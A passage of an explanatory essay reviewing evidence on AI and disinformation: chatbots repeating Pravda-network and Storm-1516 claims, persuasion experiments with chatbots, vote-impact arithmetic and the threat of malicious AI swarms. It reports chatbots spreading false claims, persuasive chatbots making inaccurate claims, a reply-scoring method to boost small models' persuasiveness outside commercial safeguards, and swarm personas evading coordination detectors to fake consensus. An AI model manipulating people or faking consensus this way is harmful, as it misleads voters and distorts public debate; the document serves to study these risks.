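That difference doesn't prove that Google detects AI text and pushes it down. Search results include many articles from before ChatGPT, which lowers the AI share. Search engines also favour sites that many others link to, whoever wrote the articles, and Visokay and colleagues found less AI text on such sites. The difference also concerns AI text in general, most of which may well be accurate.

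Ranking protects readers less when there are few reliable sources to place above false ones. Subjects like this are called data voids, and they arise, for example, when an event has only just happened or when nobody reputable has written about a rumour. In the 2010s, search engines returned Russian propaganda on some of these subjects. Simon and Altay acknowledged in *Don't Panic Yet* that AI content could have a stronger influence in data voids, but they doubted that it would do better than other content even there.

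### Chatbots and the Pravda network

A chatbot can pick up a false claim from its training data or from the web while preparing an answer. This weakens the argument from limited attention, because the claim can reach people through the chatbot's answer even if no one sees the page it came from.

The Russian "Pravda" network consists of around 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but attract few visitors, so some researchers suspected that the network was filling the web with copies of its claims so that language models would absorb them, a tactic they called "grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

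Alyukov and colleagues (2025), writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found much less disinformation when they questioned four chatbots about claims linked to the Kremlin. About 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, mainly on obscure subjects that better sources hadn't covered. They concluded that these data voids explained the references better than successful grooming did.

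Part of the gap between a third and 5 per cent comes from the questions asked. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true or imitated a user who wanted to spread it. Its result shows how chatbots handle such questions, not how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. The two explanations are also compatible, since the network's owners may well want to influence chatbots but succeed only where reliable sources are missing. Neither study could establish what the owners intended.

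### The Talarico video

A case from the 2026 midterm elections shows how quickly a data void can matter. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and others linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian network behind DCWeekly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

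NewsGuard asked several AI tools about the accusation the next morning. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, and the sources it cited didn't mention the matter. The speed suggests that the tools found the claim through web searches, since developers normally take much longer to train and release a new model. Storm-1516 may have benefited from the hours before news organisations had contradicted the video, without aiming at chatbots.

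Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, argued that chatbots had made the claim seem authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and had helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The first point is plausible, because a user who asks a question gets one confident reply instead of a list of sources to compare. There is no evidence that the claim reached a broader audience. NewsGuard tested what the chatbots would answer, but nobody has published how many people asked them about the claim. Those who did had probably already heard it elsewhere, in which case the chatbots confirmed it for them rather than spreading it to new people.

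### How many people ask, and what they are told

In a Pew Research Center survey published in October 2026, only 8 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about that year's election (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). That is still roughly 20 million people. It may not include everyone who read an AI summary above their search results, since many of them wouldn't describe that as using a chatbot.

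Records of real conversations give a similar impression. Jonathan Nagler of New York University studied two collections of queries, one from Grok and one donated by ChatGPT users, and found that between 5 and 18 per cent were about politics. People asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for advice on how to vote. People who donate their conversations may not be typical users, and a political question isn't necessarily about an election.

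Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and AI summaries with practical questions about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Their answers were accurate about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, though some models refused to answer. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

An error rate of 5 to 8 per cent is low for a single answer but adds up over several. If each answer has a 93 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, someone who asks five questions has about a 30 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Someone who is given the wrong deadline can miss the chance to vote, even if nobody tried to deceive them.

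Chatbots also did well when Mark Krass of the Brennan Center tested six of them on election conspiracy theories. Many such theories are years old, and fact-checkers have written about them at length. The Talarico claim was less than a day old when Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated it, so a chatbot that reliably rejects old falsehoods may still repeat a new one.

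## Does it change what people believe or how they vote?

AI-written text can change people's minds, and a ten-minute argument with a chatbot usually changes them more than a written message does. But most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers paid people to focus on the material, and most of the change disappears within a year. The best-known study of a real covert campaign found no measurable effect on the opinions or votes of people who had the campaign's posts in their feeds.

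### Reading propaganda and fake news

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that compared six English-language articles, probably from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns, with versions written by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. More than 8,000 American adults took part, according to Udayavani's *AI-generated propaganda as effective as original propaganda, finds new study* (2024). Among people who had read nothing on the subject, 24 per cent agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 44 per cent of those who had read GPT-3's version and 47 per cent of those who had read the original.

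Without human help, GPT-3's articles were less persuasive than the originals. When a person edited the instructions and threw out the weaker articles, the rest were on average at least as persuasive as the originals, according to a policy brief by Goldstein, Chao and Grossman (2024).

The 20-point rise may be so large partly because respondents answered right after reading one side of a story, with nothing to set against it. The comparison between the two kinds of article is more informative, because it suggests that a propagandist could have replaced human writers with GPT-3 and lost very little persuasiveness. This fits with the Russian site DCWeekly, whose articles seemed no less credible to readers after it switched to AI.

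Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, tested whether people find AI fakes more believable than human ones. In May and June 2025 they surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries and showed each person eight short news items about the war in Ukraine. Half the items were true and half were false, and GPT-4o had written and illustrated half of each kind. On a scale from 1 (not real at all) to 4 (completely real), false items scored 2.12 if people had written them and about 2.17 if GPT-4o had. True items scored about 2.6. Respondents rated 34 per cent of the false items as mostly or completely real, against 57 per cent of the true ones. They were willing to share 31 per cent of the AI items and 29 per cent of the human ones.

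The AI items therefore had a slight advantage, too small to matter much in practice. But the researchers gave GPT-4o headlines from the human-written items and asked it to elaborate, so it did not make up the false stories itself. Local experts also translated all the items from English, which may have removed differences in style that readers would have noticed. There were only eight false stories, all about one war. The survey measured how believable people found these items, but not whether reading them changed anyone's view of the war.

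Most of the AI misinformation that X users flag is pictures and videos, but text may be more persuasive. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, drew on 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants and concluded that text was the more immediate risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods*. People have apparently become more suspicious of images after seeing many crude fakes.

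### Arguing with a chatbot

Newer experiments let participants converse with the model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss topics from a list of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had not had a persuasive conversation.

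The average shift was 9.4 points. A conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The study may have had too few participants to detect the difference, or its models may have supplied fewer facts.

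Telling the models about the participant added less than half a point, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. Model size mattered somewhat more. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently in the final stages, differed by 3.5 points.

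Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make chatbots more persuasive by training a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. With this method, the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 to 9 points, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. They warn that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots this way and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But their own scoring model was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's service, so anyone copying their set-up exactly would still depend on OpenAI.

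Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied support for candidates instead of policies. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The effect was stronger among people who had opposed the candidate.

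The same team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opponents moved by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About one in ten participants in those two countries reported a different voting intention after the experiment, compared with one in 25 in the United States. The shift also reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Opinions of Harris and Trump were probably harder to change because Americans had already heard so much about both.

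Counts of people who changed their voting intention are less reliable than average shifts. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 21 people who had not planned to vote for Harris switched to her after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot, and one in 35 switched to Trump after talking with a pro-Trump one. Some people give different answers when asked the same question twice, so chance may account for some of these switches.

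### Many facts, some of them false

In both studies, the models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less well. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that a chatbot lost more than half of its effect when Lin and colleagues stopped it from using facts.

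When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten, but the share that was accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would produce an average shift of 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

A model that has to keep producing evidence for one side may run out of good evidence. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but that test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts.

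Experiments suggest that people don't notice when the other side of a conversation makes false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims in a conversation and the participant's sense that the other side had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

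These experiments were designed mainly to compare AI with skilled people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had been paid to prepare for about eight hours. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. Its advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

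Most of the effect then wore off. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same statements again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About 14 per cent of AI's effect therefore remained, compared with 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect after one month in the 2025 study.

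### From opinions to actions

People who change their minds don't necessarily act on their new opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with people who chatted with an AI about something neutral, those who talked with a persuasive chatbot were more likely to sign, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

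The instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions but the least effective of eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but got extra signatures mainly from people who already did.

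The researchers also found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 sets of conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, an operator who wants to get supporters to vote may need different messages from one who wants to convert opponents, and most studies have tested only conversion.

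Signing a petition takes a minute, and the participants did it right after the conversation. Voting takes more effort and usually happens days or weeks later. The comparison with professional fundraisers shows how much a delay can matter. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked with the AI gave about 15 pence more. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the fundraisers.

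### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

People in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics and were paid for it. In the comparison with debaters and fundraisers, the conversations about politics lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people who come across a political bot in a feed will talk to it for that long. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which may have made them warier than people who mistake a bot for an ordinary user.

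The participants also heard only one side. In an election, they would also hear from the other side, friends, journalists and advertisements. If both sides used equally persuasive chatbots and reached the same number of people, much of the effect would cancel out.

Short follow-ups can make an effect look more important than it is, but experiments can also miss effects that build up slowly. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a single short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also calculated that detecting the build-up from repeated exposure would require an unrealistic number of participants. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day for a year might change more than these studies can measure.

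The effects of chatbots and advertising are also hard to compare. David Rand, one of Lin's co-authors, told Scientific American that the American effect was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai say political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. But a shift of 2 or 3 points on a scale of support does not mean that 2 or 3 per cent of people changed their vote. A campaign can also show a 30-second advertisement to millions of people who never asked for it, while a chatbot can persuade only voters who take part in a conversation.

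A field test would avoid many of these problems, but researchers have run almost none. The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit came close, although the people it reached had asked others to argue with them. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect it to remain difficult to change public opinion durably and on a large scale even if AI becomes widespread, because most people follow little political news. The rapid decay found in the September follow-up supports this forecast.

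### How many votes?

A simple calculation shows how the pieces fit together:

votes changed = voters × share exposed × shift × share of the shift that lasts.

Suppose a campaign reaches 2 per cent of 1,000,000 voters and shifts their vote by 3 percentage points, and a third of that shift lasts until election day. The campaign then changes 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × ⅓ = 200 votes. If all 200 people switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap changes by 400 votes. Overturning a lead of one percentage point, or 10,000 votes, would take about 25 times as many switches.

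The calculation assumes that a 3-point shift changes three votes for every 100 people reached. This roughly matches Lin and colleagues' American results, where a shift of 2 to 3 points accompanied one person in 25 reporting a new voting intention. But a shift on a scale could change no votes if everyone only felt slightly warmer towards a candidate they still didn't choose.

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so a factor's importance depends on how much it varies in practice. The table changes one factor at a time and holds the others fixed.

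| Factor | Low value | Votes changed | High value | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters exposed | 0.1% | 10 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Shift among those exposed | 0.5 points | 33 | 12 points | 800 |
| Share of the shift that lasts | 14% | 84 | 100% | 600 |

The high value for the shift is close to the best chatbots' effect immediately after a conversation, and the low value for the share that lasts comes from the follow-up after five to ten months. All of the shift would last if the campaign reached people on their way to vote. The range for exposure is a guess, but a post can easily reach a few hundred people or tens of millions. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* also argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive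 than average ones.

The most persuasive formats may also be the hardest to spread. If a third of the shift lasts, a chatbot that moves people by 12 points but reaches only 0.1 per cent of a million voters changes 40 votes, while a video that moves people by half a point but reaches 40 per cent of them changes about 667. AI companies could be an exception, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to their chatbots every week. If a company or someone with control over its model gave the answers a political slant, the slant could reach a large audience.

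The effect also depends on who sees the material. If four fifths of the people a campaign reaches already support its candidate, only the remaining fifth have votes it could change, and the 200 votes in the example fall to 40.

### The Russian accounts of 2016

Before the 2016 election, staff at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans on Twitter. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and linked their answers to the posts in their feeds.

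The researchers estimate that at least 32 million American users could have seen posts from Russian-sponsored accounts in the eight months before the election. But 1 per cent of the survey's participants accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the final month, participants had an average of about four posts a day from the Russian accounts in their feeds, though the median was zero. They had an average of 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians.

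People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. If the operation was meant to win votes for Trump, it mostly reached people who were going to vote for him anyway. Most of the posts appeared in people's feeds because an ordinary account they followed had retweeted them, so few people had gone looking for them.

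Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how much exposure people had and changes in their opinions, polarisation or voting.

That is good evidence against a large effect on typical users, but it can't rule out a small one. In the invented example above, the lasting effect on people who see the material is one percentage point. Researchers simply comparing exposed and unexposed voters would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Eady and colleagues asked the same people repeatedly, which makes a study more precise, but their sample was far smaller. Exposure was also heavily concentrated, and 1 per cent of the sample is only 15 people, so if the posts strongly affected a few heavy users, the study would probably have missed it.

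The researchers also did not assign exposure at random, and statistical adjustments may not remove all the differences between people whose feeds contained many Russian posts and the rest. They recorded which posts were in a person's feed, not which ones the person read. The result covers only Twitter, not the agency's Facebook and Instagram pages or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked during the same campaign.

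With language models, the agency could have produced many more posts in better English, but those posts wouldn't have changed many votes if they had mostly reached the same committed Republicans.

### True stories that mislead

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied the same multiplication to real data to estimate how much different kinds of Facebook links had reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19 in early 2021. For each link, they multiplied the number of views by the estimated effect of one view, then added up the results.

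In a hypothetical example, a false story gets 100,000 views and lowers each viewer's intention to get vaccinated by 2 percentage points, while a misleading but accurate story gets 50 million views and lowers it by 0.2 points. The false story is ten times as persuasive, but it reduces intended vaccinations by the equivalent of 2,000, compared with 100,000 for the accurate one.

*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) measured the effect of a small number of stories in experiments with 18,725 people in total, then used crowd workers' ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links, too many to test one by one. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* reports that the best predictor of harm was how strongly a story implied that vaccines were dangerous, and that whether the story was true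 mattered less.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more harmful per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links, or 0.3 per cent. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines did 46 times as much damage in total, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. The researchers estimate that the unflagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by about 2.3 percentage points per American Facebook user, which implies about 0.05 points for the flagged ones. More than 50 million people saw one unflagged story, the *Chicago Tribune*'s accurate report about a doctor who died after a vaccination, according to MIT Sloan (2024). That is several times the total views of all the flagged links.

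Across about 233 million users, a drop of 2.3 percentage points means about 5.4 million fewer people intended to get vaccinated. The researchers' estimate of about three million fewer vaccinated people is lower because many people who intend to get vaccinated never do. Both figures depend on how the effects of many stories add up in one person, and the true total is smaller if the tenth alarming headline has less effect than the first.

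The factor of 46 compares flagged with unflagged links, and some of the unflagged stories may have been false, because fact-checkers can't check everything. Facebook also showed flagged posts to fewer people at the time, so without fact-checking, false links might have had a larger share of views and done more damage.

The study covered only links to web pages, not AI pictures and videos posted directly on a platform. Nobody has published a similar calculation for those.

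## Does it change public debate without persuading anyone?

A covert campaign can change what people talk about for a few days, even if it changes nobody's opinion. In the week after one Russian operation released an invented story about Ukraine's president, an average of about 8 per cent of the posts about him on X mentioned it. Researchers also fear that crowds of AI accounts will make rare opinions look common, and that people who hear a lot about fakes will stop trusting real news. There is less evidence for these two effects, and it is hard to tell how much AI contributes to any of the three.

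Most studies of persuasion would miss such effects because they compare people who saw a message with people who did not. If a false story sets off a week of argument, people in both groups may hear about it, and the comparison will show little difference.

### Cartier, yachts and a Bugatti

Narrative laundering means planting an invented story, having paid or friendly accounts spread it, and letting real users pass it on. The KGB used the technique during the Cold War.

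In the autumn of 2023, a false story claimed that Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, had spent over a million dollars at Cartier in New York. The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska's $1.1m Cartier haul* traced part of how it spread. An account called Woke Martin put links to an article making the claim under posts by politicians and right-leaning influencers. The account had only just started posting, and its 300 or so followers were all empty accounts. Accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers then picked the story up, and the Russian embassy in Britain shared it.

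The story came from Storm-1516, the operation behind the DCWeekly website and, probably, the Talarico video. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes it as publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025), the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that this agency had funded John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia. Dougan denies any links to the Russian government and told NewsGuard that he had never heard of Storm-1516.

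*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, *PNAS*, 2026) measured how much stories released by Storm-1516 changed the conversation. It examined 11 stories from July 2023 to December 2024, all about luxuries that the Zelenskyys had supposedly bought, such as yachts, a French vineyard and a Bugatti. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the Cartier story, for example, and it is hard to discuss that story without naming Cartier. The researchers could therefore count posts that contained both names and treat nearly all of them as reactions to the story.

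For each story and each week, they calculated

change = share of Zelenskyy posts with the story's keywords − average share in the four weeks before release,

and averaged the results over the 11 stories. They did the same for Google searches, using Google's index of search interest. For a broader measure, they had a version of GPT-4o read a random sample of 40,000 posts about Zelenskyy and label those that accused him of corruption or implied it.

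| | X posts with a story's keywords | X posts alleging corruption | Google searches with a story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before release | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Change in first week | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| Change in second week | +0.9 points | −0.6 points | +2.5 points |
| Change in third week | +1.6 points | −0.6 points | +0.8 points |

X users wrote an average of about 75,000 posts a day about Zelenskyy, so 7.6 per cent of a typical week's posts is roughly 40,000. The effect on X was mostly over after a week, and the later changes in the share of posts alleging corruption are too small to distinguish from zero. Searches took longer to fall back. The first-week estimate for searches is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.6 to 10 points, and people may have searched because they doubted the story. But the searches suggest that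 real people had noticed it.

### What the 8 per cent includes

The keyword count includes every post that mentions a story, even if the writer was debunking or mocking it. But debunking can't explain the rise in posts alleging corruption, because the model put fact-checks in a separate category, which made up only 0.3 per cent of the sample.

Mockery is harder to separate from accusation because the model had no category for it and was given only a post's text, without pictures or the rest of the thread. It may therefore have labelled some sarcastic posts as accusations. When two people checked 299 posts, they agreed with 87 per cent of the model's corruption labels, but the model had missed 42 per cent of the posts they thought alleged corruption.

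The count also includes posts by accounts working for the operation. Viginum, a French government agency, examined 77 of Storm-1516's stories and found that paid influencers did most of the early spreading. It didn't find large networks of bots. When Warren and colleagues repeated their analysis without the fifth of users with the fewest followers, the effects were as large or larger. This makes it less likely that bots explain the effects, but the analysis still includes paid influencers, who have many followers. Some of the 8 per cent is therefore paid promotion, and the study can't show how much is the public's response.

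The other risk is coincidence. People were unlikely to start writing about Zelenskyy and Bugattis without the operators' stories, but they accuse him of corruption for many reasons, including real scandals in Ukraine. If the operators timed their stories for weeks when Western aid was in the news, some of the 6.8 points would have appeared anyway.

The 11 stories were also unusually suitable for this kind of study. They make up about half of the 21 known Storm-1516 stories about the couple in that period and 17 per cent of all 65 known stories. The list can include only stories that somebody noticed and linked to the operation, so it probably leaves out some that got almost no attention. A story about a president's wife on a shopping spree may also interest people more than most propaganda does.

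The study's largest claim is doubtful. Storm-1516 released nearly one story a week, and the researchers suggest that if the others spread as well as the 11 they studied, the campaign influenced 7 to 10 per cent of the discussion of its targeted topics throughout the 18 months. But the stories covered many topics. Even if all 21 stories about the Zelenskyys had spread as well as those 11, they would have made up only about 2 per cent of the discussion of the couple over the whole period. On average over the 78 weeks, the 11 stories raised the share of posts alleging corruption from roughly 10 to 11 per cent.

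### Does talk matter without belief?

Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that any marketing company would celebrate an 8 per cent share, and that the Russians "aren't trying to target necessarily beliefs". He and his co-authors argue that politicians may assume the issues people discuss online are the ones their voters care about. They cite research showing that American legislators follow the public's choice of issues more often than they lead it, and respond most to their own supporters. If so, a campaign could influence policy without changing any voter's mind.

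The best evidence that these stories change public debate without persuading anyone is a single case. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story on X and called aid to Ukraine "the most corrupt money scheme of any foreign war". She had long opposed the aid, so the story gave her an argument for a position she already held. Nobody has shown that any of these stories changed a vote in Congress.

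The stories seem to be written for people who already lean toward their message. In an article for Lawfare, the Clemson team described a fake video, probably by Storm-1516, that was aimed at Donald Trump's supporters. Its message was short and simple, and it showed masked men but no unit badges or landmarks that could have exposed the fraud.

### How much of this is due to AI?

The Clemson study can't answer this because it doesn't compare stories made with AI to stories made without it. One person could have written eleven stories in 18 months, and the stories spread because paid influencers with large followings posted them.

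AI may have helped in less direct ways. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that DCWeekly doubled its output after it began using a language model, and an invented story looks more credible on a site full of ordinary news. Fake witnesses and documents are also cheaper to make than they were in 2023. But the study shows the power of narrative laundering, so it would be wrong to cite the 8 per cent as an effect of AI.

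### The argument about AI swarms

Storm-1516 pays people who already have an audience, but an operator with good enough AI might be able to invent the people as well. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026), 22 researchers warn of malicious "swarms", which they define as sets of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, and adapt to how people and platforms respond. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once.

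In the scenario they describe, one operator runs thousands of such personas, which divide the work. The agents work out who is connected to whom, join communities that seem receptive, and copy their slang. Their posts and timing vary, so detectors that look for accounts behaving alike miss them. The agents also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that get the best response.

Once established, the agents express the same view in many unconnected communities and like one another's posts. People who see this think many others have reached the same view independently. Since people take cues from what others seem to think, some adjust their own opinions and repeat the view. Andrea Baronchelli, one of the authors, called this a shift "from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms" in City St George's *AI swarms could fake public consensus*.

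Small communities would be the easiest targets because it takes fewer fake accounts to change which side appears to have the majority. In a hypothetical local forum where 60 people argue for a new road and 40 argue against it, 21 fake opponents could create an apparent majority against the road without writing a convincing post. In a debate with 60,000 supporters and 40,000 opponents, it would take more than 20,000.

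Schroeder and colleagues also predict harassment by thousands of personas, a retreat into private groups, and a loss of confidence in courts and election authorities that could make it easier to justify postponing an election. They call these pathways "conditional claims that may materialize", and list forces that could weaken them, such as growing scepticism towards unverified posts.

### What researchers have observed so far

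Nobody has found a swarm that fits the definition. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Daniel Thilo Schroeder is the lead author of both papers. In the later one, from October 2026, he and his colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement and AI supplying volume and translation.

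Parts of the argument have some support. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, AI accounts took part in a forum for four months without the moderators noticing. In a simulation described in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), AI agents with minimal information about their peers coordinated nearly as strongly as agents that planned their strategy together. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that networks of bots run on language models have also appeared on real platforms. But one such network, fox8, was so far from adapting to its audience that it posted ChatGPT's refusals.

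There is also evidence that people follow an apparent crowd. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025), researchers promoted one of several opinions to participants without revealing its source. When they promoted the second most popular opinion, it overtook the most popular one in 70 per cent of cases. The effect is large, but a runner-up may need only a few converts to take the lead. Nobody knows whether the converts would have kept their new opinion for long.

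The central claim is that many voices are more persuasive than one. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people shifted their opinions more when they talked with several AI agents instead of one. But several agents can also send more messages, which alone might explain the difference.

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, simulated a social network of 12 AI agents that posted, voted on each other's posts and updated their opinions over six rounds. In one version, a single hostile account pushed an argument, and in the other, four hostile accounts took turns pushing it. In both versions, each agent saw exactly one hostile post per round after the first round. On an opinion scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved the agents 0.06 points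 more than one account in simulations with smaller models, and 0.04 points less with larger ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This suggests that extra accounts may be useful mainly because they reach more people or post more often. But it is weak evidence about people, because every participant was a language model and every topic was a platform rule, such as labels for AI content. The test also left out the situation that most worries the swarm researchers, an apparent majority of hostile posts, because each agent's feed contained one hostile post and four ordinary ones.

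Evidence from real platforms shows much cruder activity. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X. Political claims made up 0.038 per cent of their posts, and most of the rest was commercial. The accounts often mentioned outsiders, but most reactions came from within their own network. X had suspended 97 per cent of the accounts. The study covered only accounts that behaved alike, so its results describe typical manipulation on the platform and can't rule out rare swarms skilful enough to avoid that pattern.

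### Objections to the swarm argument

Schroeder and colleagues say that human labour limited the 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, and that AI can help overcome such limits. But even with cheaper labour, a new persona starts without followers.

That objection is weaker for forums, comment sections and group chats, where people already there can see a newcomer's reply. The Zurich accounts needed no followers, since the person who had started the discussion was likely to read the replies. If swarms succeed anywhere, they will probably succeed first in places like these, and researchers have less data on such places than on X.

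The prediction of damage to democracy has less evidence behind it than the earlier steps. Martini and Brodersen cite a review of more than 1,500 publications that found no robust evidence of disinformation eroding democracy, especially in the global North. The review, published in December 2024, covers older techniques, so it doesn't rule out damage from new ones. But it means the prediction can't rest on a record of past harm.

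The effect on public debate could differ in other countries. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues examine Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict and weak media leave fewer checks on false stories. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, so few would see a swarm's posts directly. But those online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, whose impressions reach others through radio and conversation. A journalist who mistakes posts on X for national opinion could pass on a false consensus to people who have never been online. This resembles the Clemson team's argument about politicians, and neither has been tested.

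The swarm article also predicts that operators will "groom" language models through their training data, and it cites the Pravda network as a sign that this has begun. In a test for GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from pro-Kremlin sites in about 70 per cent of their 128 answers. The questions concerned data voids, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary questions. GDI attributes the problem to models retrieving web pages when they answer, rather than to their training data. Developers can fix this without retraining a model, for example by excluding known propaganda sites from searches.

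### The liar's dividend

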